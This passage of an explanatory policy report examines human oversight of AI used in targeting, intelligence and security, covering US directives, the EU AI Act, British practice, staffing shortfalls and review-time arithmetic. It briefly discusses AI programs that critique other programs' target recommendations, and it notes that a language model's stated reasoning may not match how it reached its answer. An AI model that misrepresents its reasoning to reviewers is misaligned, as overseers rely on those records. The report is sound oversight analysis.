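| Who answers for it | The analyst who releases the report | The owner of the threshold | The person who approves the action or sets the limits |
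| When permission ends | When newer evidence replaces the sources | On a fixed expiry date | When the task ends or the system reaches a limit |
| How to correct a mistake | Send a correction to everyone who received the claim | Let the person affected, or an independent reviewer, contest the score | Stop the system and undo the action |
| What to audit | Statements against the originals | Cases on both sides of the threshold | Approved, refused and automatic actions |

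**Analysis.** A second reader is most useful before a report is released, because copies spread afterwards. Suppose an intelligence office sends its warehouse report to 40 people, and ten of them copy a sentence into their own reports. A correction sent to the original 40 will not reach everyone who read the other ten reports. The office could number each report and require anyone who quotes it to include the number, so that corrections can also reach readers of the reports that quote it. If a commander needs an answer before the second reader has finished, the analyst can release it to that commander alone, marked as unchecked, and keep it out of shared databases until the review is complete.

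**Prediction.** Unless someone is responsible for setting the threshold, the supplier's default may determine how many people a security service investigates. The responsible official should sign a plain statement of what the threshold does, so that they cannot later claim the software made the choice. For the invented country of 2,000,000 people, the statement might read: "This threshold flags about 2,160 people, of whom 160 are planning attacks. It misses another 40."

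An expiry date on a score limits the harm from old data. If a woman's score depends on a phone she gave away in March, a 90-day limit forces the service to recalculate or delete the score by June. The limit must also apply to copies that other agencies hold. The validation should expire as well, because attackers change their methods.

People can contest a score only if they know it exists and someone other than its author considers the challenge. A traveller who is searched on every trip could show that the database has confused her with someone else, without learning how the program works. If the score must stay secret from her, an official with full access could argue her case. British courts do something similar in some closed hearings, where special advocates (security-cleared lawyers) represent people who may not see the evidence against them. Armed forces can't invite a potential target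 to object, so the nearest substitute is an officer assigned to argue that the person is a civilian, with enough time to do so before the strike.

**Operations.** The choice between approval and preset limits depends largely on how quickly the action takes effect and whether anyone can reverse it. Suppose a guard needs 30 seconds to notice a wrong action and press a stop button. If software blocks an internet address within one second, the guard can't prevent the block but can lift it and prevent further ones. If the software sends a drone that needs two minutes to reach the fence, the guard can call it back before it arrives. A human on the loop therefore has much more control over the drone than over the block.

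Engineers should also test what happens after someone presses stop. If the port's program finishes its current batch before stopping, it might place 30 more holds. An air strike needs approval while there is still time to cancel it, and headquarters must be able to reach the crew.

### Precautions under the laws of war

The laws of war impose duties on people, whatever tools they use. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least reduce civilian harm, and must not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible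 precautions.

Source tracing in the procedure corresponds to verification, and the duty to cancel requires a stop control that works until the last possible moment. "Feasible" generally means practicable in the circumstances at the time, so a reviewer can spend longer checking a fixed building than a mobile launcher. The rule does not specify how long a reviewer needs or what a log should contain.

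Software also cannot settle whether civilian harm would be excessive. It might estimate that 12 civilians are in a building, but no accepted formula weighs 12 lives against the value of a fuel depot, so the commander must make that judgement. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions without explicitly limiting where they may use AI in reaching them.

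### The gap in Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities.

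Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive covers fully autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but omits systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. This boundary is odd because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that point out or prioritise targets for an operator. A program that ranks targets would therefore come under the directive if engineers built it into a missile launcher, but probably not if it ran at a headquarters that sent orders to the same launcher.

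Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to require a named person accountable for each engagement, careful review of each AI-generated target at every stage, legal reviews of the software, and records of its outputs and written reasoning. A language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so the records should also include the sources it received.

Congress may close the gap. A House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That wording includes planning and the choice of weapons, and could extend to a translation that puts a building on a target list. But the Pentagon would write the guidelines, so the bill would not by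 itself guarantee anyone more time or evidence. A separate provision from Senator Mark Kelly is meant to keep people in charge of lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. In mid-November, Congress had not agreed on a final bill, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain.

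The Pentagon wants to revise the directive too, partly for other reasons. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael told senators in May the directive "absolutely needs updating". He cited lessons from Iran, but his examples were mine-hunting machines and interceptors that must hit a missile within 90 seconds of its launch. A revision could therefore loosen the rules for such weapons without adding any for decision support.

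### The January 2026 strategy and civilian agencies

A Pentagon memo of January 2026 promised an "AI-first" fighting force, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The memo may have weakened the requirement for appropriate human judgement in practice by giving priority to speed, but it does not seem to have repealed it. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement. This is doubtful because Michael treated Directive 3000.09 as current policy in May, and a June letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, still relied on the directive's wording.

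The government also began to require AI companies to allow "any lawful use" of their products. Anthropic refused to drop its limits, including one on weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the company be designated a "supply chain risk", and the dispute went to court. Whatever the outcome, under an "any lawful use" clause only the law and the armed forces' own rules restrict use, so gaps in those rules matter more.

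Civilian security agencies have separate policies. The Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI output for arrests, searches, seizures or civil penalties. But MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* notes that a revised directive does not count translation or transcription as such reliance. Staff could therefore follow the rule and still base a search solely on a message that AI had mistranslated, even though a second reader would be especially useful in that case. The department's chief AI officer may also waive the directive's prohibitions, but not legal requirements, and must document the reasons.

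### The EU AI Act and its exclusions

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their outputs, and stop them. These systems include many used in policing, border control and critical infrastructure. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not set a minimum review time or require organisations to measure how many errors their reviewers catch.

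For systems that identify people remotely from faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A gate that checks whether a guard matches the photograph on his own pass does not need two reviewers, because it only verifies a claimed identity. EU or national law can also waive the rule for police, border and asylum authorities on the grounds that two checks would be disproportionate. These authorities are among the most likely users, so the exception could cover much of these systems' use.

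The Act bans predictions that an individual will commit a crime if those predictions rely solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use software to support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Because of the word "solely", a police force might argue that one extra fact takes its system outside the ban. The ban generally does not cover scores for districts, although these can lead police to patrol the same streets indefinitely.

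This ban has applied since February 2025. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, to 2 December 2027 for most systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, organisations may adopt the two-person check voluntarily, or national rules may require it.

Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are outside the Act, even when a private company runs them. But if an intelligence service passes a suspect score to the police for an ordinary criminal investigation, the Act covers the police's use of it. The record of permitted uses would show when an output moves from an exempt use to one the Act covers. Cyber defence is also largely outside the high-risk rules, because software used only for cybersecurity does not count as a safety component of critical infrastructure.

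### British defence and the intelligence services

British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence accepts that this can mean live supervision or limits that people set beforehand. JSP 936, a 2024 directive that is internal policy rather than law, covers AI throughout defence and therefore decision support.

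Under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the armed forces could lawfully attack a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. An article in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical commander who is a lawful target but is secretly discussing a ceasefire. Killing him would probably end the talks. A program with no information about the talks could rank him first, and a reviewer who checked only his identity and the expected civilian deaths would approve the attack.

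Intelligence agencies answer mainly to bodies that examine how they obtain and use private data. In Britain, independent judicial commissioners must approve many surveillance warrants, a parliamentary committee examines the agencies' work, and a tribunal hears complaints. A warrant only establishes that access to someone's messages is necessary and proportionate, so the agencies still need their own second readers to check that software has translated or summarised the messages correctly.

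American law has begun to address AI performance. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) describes two sections of the 2026 defence act, which Congress was then about to pass. One requires intelligence agencies to track the effectiveness, safety and fairness of their AI, and the other requires testing standards for publicly available models. Toh calls these rules "threadbare" compared with White House guidance from 2024, which required independent reviews and protection for whistleblowers but let agencies waive its safeguards. Standards for a model can't replace checks on individual reports, because a chatbot that passes every test could still misread a ship's cargo.

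### Offices without enough staff

Oversight bodies need enough staff to do their work. On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's responsible-AI programme. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts as of February, and 29 of 64 planned measures were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

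The Pentagon is building more than 300 projects with AI. Three people who each spent 1,800 hours a year only reviewing those projects would have about 18 hours for each, and ten people would have about 60. Other offices also test AI systems, but the division provides expertise that project staff told the GAO they needed.

The Pentagon's working group on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that four parts of the department had problems during that time that joint work could have eased. The group still has no charter that defines its duties or how often it meets. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to write one and to address a staff shortage.

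The GAO also surveyed officials about ten projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Some projects were at an early stage, so their teams may still fix this. The GAO selected the ten projects, so they may not be representative. Even a random sample of ten would be compatible with misaligned requirements in anywhere from about 12% to 74% of all projects. The principles are in a 2021 memo. In comments quoted by KJZZ, the GAO's Alissa Czyz distinguished the memo from a binding "department instruction".

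Cuts have also affected the people who look for civilians near targets. In 2022, Congress required the Pentagon to create a centre for civilian protection, which was intended to place specialists inside targeting teams. Current and former employees told ProPublica that the centre's mission had lost about 90% of its staff by the time of the Minab strike, in a report carried by Salon's *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* (2026). A procedure that assigns a civilian-harm reviewer to every target will not work if only a handful of reviewers remain.

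### Approval of every act

Few people in the American debate argue openly that machines should decide whom to kill. Hegseth told senators in spring 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Vice President J.D. Vance also wants military personnel to have the final say, according to Defense Daily's *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision Go Or No Go, Vance Says*. The dispute is largely about what must happen before a human decides.

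*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The hearing was held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives. The witness list in the Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) includes people from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university, but nobody representing the Pentagon or a supplier. The hearing is therefore better evidence of the critics' case than of the whole debate.

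Supporters of individual approval want a person to examine each target and take responsibility for approving it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that federal law does not clearly prevent weapons from killing people without real human control. Individual approval makes it harder for a team or a program to obscure who is responsible. It also limits attacks to the number reviewers can handle, which supporters may see as an advantage.

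The practical objection is lack of time. At 1,000 recommendations a day, the 20 reviewers described earlier had 14.4 minutes for each. If they had to review every target at four stages, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways' proposal might require, they would have 3.6 minutes per stage. An army that adopts this rule has to carry out fewer attacks or employ many more reviewers, or reviewers will approve targets without examining them.

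### Oversight at machine speed

The article in War on the Rocks argues that armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight and also gain the full advantage of AI. It calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That figure assumes one person deciding one case at a time around the clock. Ten people working in parallel for the same 24 hours would have about 14 minutes per case, so the problem is real but less extreme.

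The article proposes that governments agree now on which judgements must remain human. It also proposes using AI to help with oversight, where one program could look for legal, ethical and strategic objections to another's recommendations. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommended attacks are wrong, and reviewers who spend 14.4 minutes on each case catch 20 of them. If a critic program instead selects the 200 most doubtful cases, which include 35 of the errors, reviewers can spend 72 minutes on each in the same total time. If they catch 80% of those errors, they stop 28 wrong attacks instead of 20.

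But nobody examines the other 800 recommendations before they go ahead, and 15 of them are wrong. The gain also disappears if the critic relies on the same outdated database. If only 20 of the errors were among its 200 cases, reviewers would catch 16, fewer than before. Supporters of individual approval may reject the proposal even if it reduces mistakes, because it weakens the principle that a person considers every attack.

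The article acknowledges that such a design has to deal with automation bias, opaque reasoning and software that limits which options a commander sees. Armed forces could test the design with planted errors before relying on it.

### Restrictions on some uses

Some critics think better procedures are not enough. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium until states meet several conditions. One is that systems work at a speed and scale within their users' cognitive capacities. Others concern reliable and lawfully gathered data, informed decisions about life and death, and outputs that people can explain and trace.

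This position is strongest where nobody can contest an output and a mistake is fatal, as when a score helps put a person on a strike list. But its conditions are hard to turn into tests. Unless both sides accept a minimum catch rate, a government could claim that 14 minutes per target is within its officers' capacity, and a critic could disagree. A broad moratorium could also remove useful protection, such as software that checks target lists against recent pictures of schools.

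States might agree more easily on banned uses than on banned software, because the same classifier can be used to count trucks or to recommend them as targets. International talks have concentrated on a narrower subject, autonomous weapons. In September 2026, governments meeting under the Convention on Conventional Weapons discussed a draft that combines prohibitions and regulations for these weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) welcomes the draft as a framework. An agreement on autonomous weapons would not necessarily cover a system that recommends targets to a person.

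### Fewer barriers to adoption

The American government's main concern is that slow approval leaves its forces exposed. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that President Trump told the armed forces and security agencies in June 2026 to adopt AI faster. In a September speech, Hegseth argued that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (*Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, The Straits Times).

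His September memo on counter-drone weapons shows this in practice. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, every approval step must have a responsible owner and a deadline, and lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Services may reuse each other's test results, and approvers may issue temporary permission when tests suggest a low or manageable risk. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the Pentagon issued a corrected copy in November.

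Counting delay as a risk is sensible, since soldiers may die while a working defence awaits approval. Named owners and deadlines would improve almost any oversight procedure. But the memo requires a signed explanation only when a request is rejected, which could make approval the easier choice for an unsure official. Requiring an equally clear reason for each approval would correct this with little extra work.

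The memo also covers how quickly units receive equipment, and the Pentagon says it does not change the rules for using that equipment. Speed is easier to justify in defence against drones than in a planned air strike, because the target is usually a machine and the crew may have only seconds. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in targeting needs congressional oversight, but that controls should not constrain it unnecessarily. He expects the difficulty will be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the software improves. Expiry dates could help, because an approver would have to look at current test results before renewing a restriction. Those results might justify tightening the restriction instead of loosening it.
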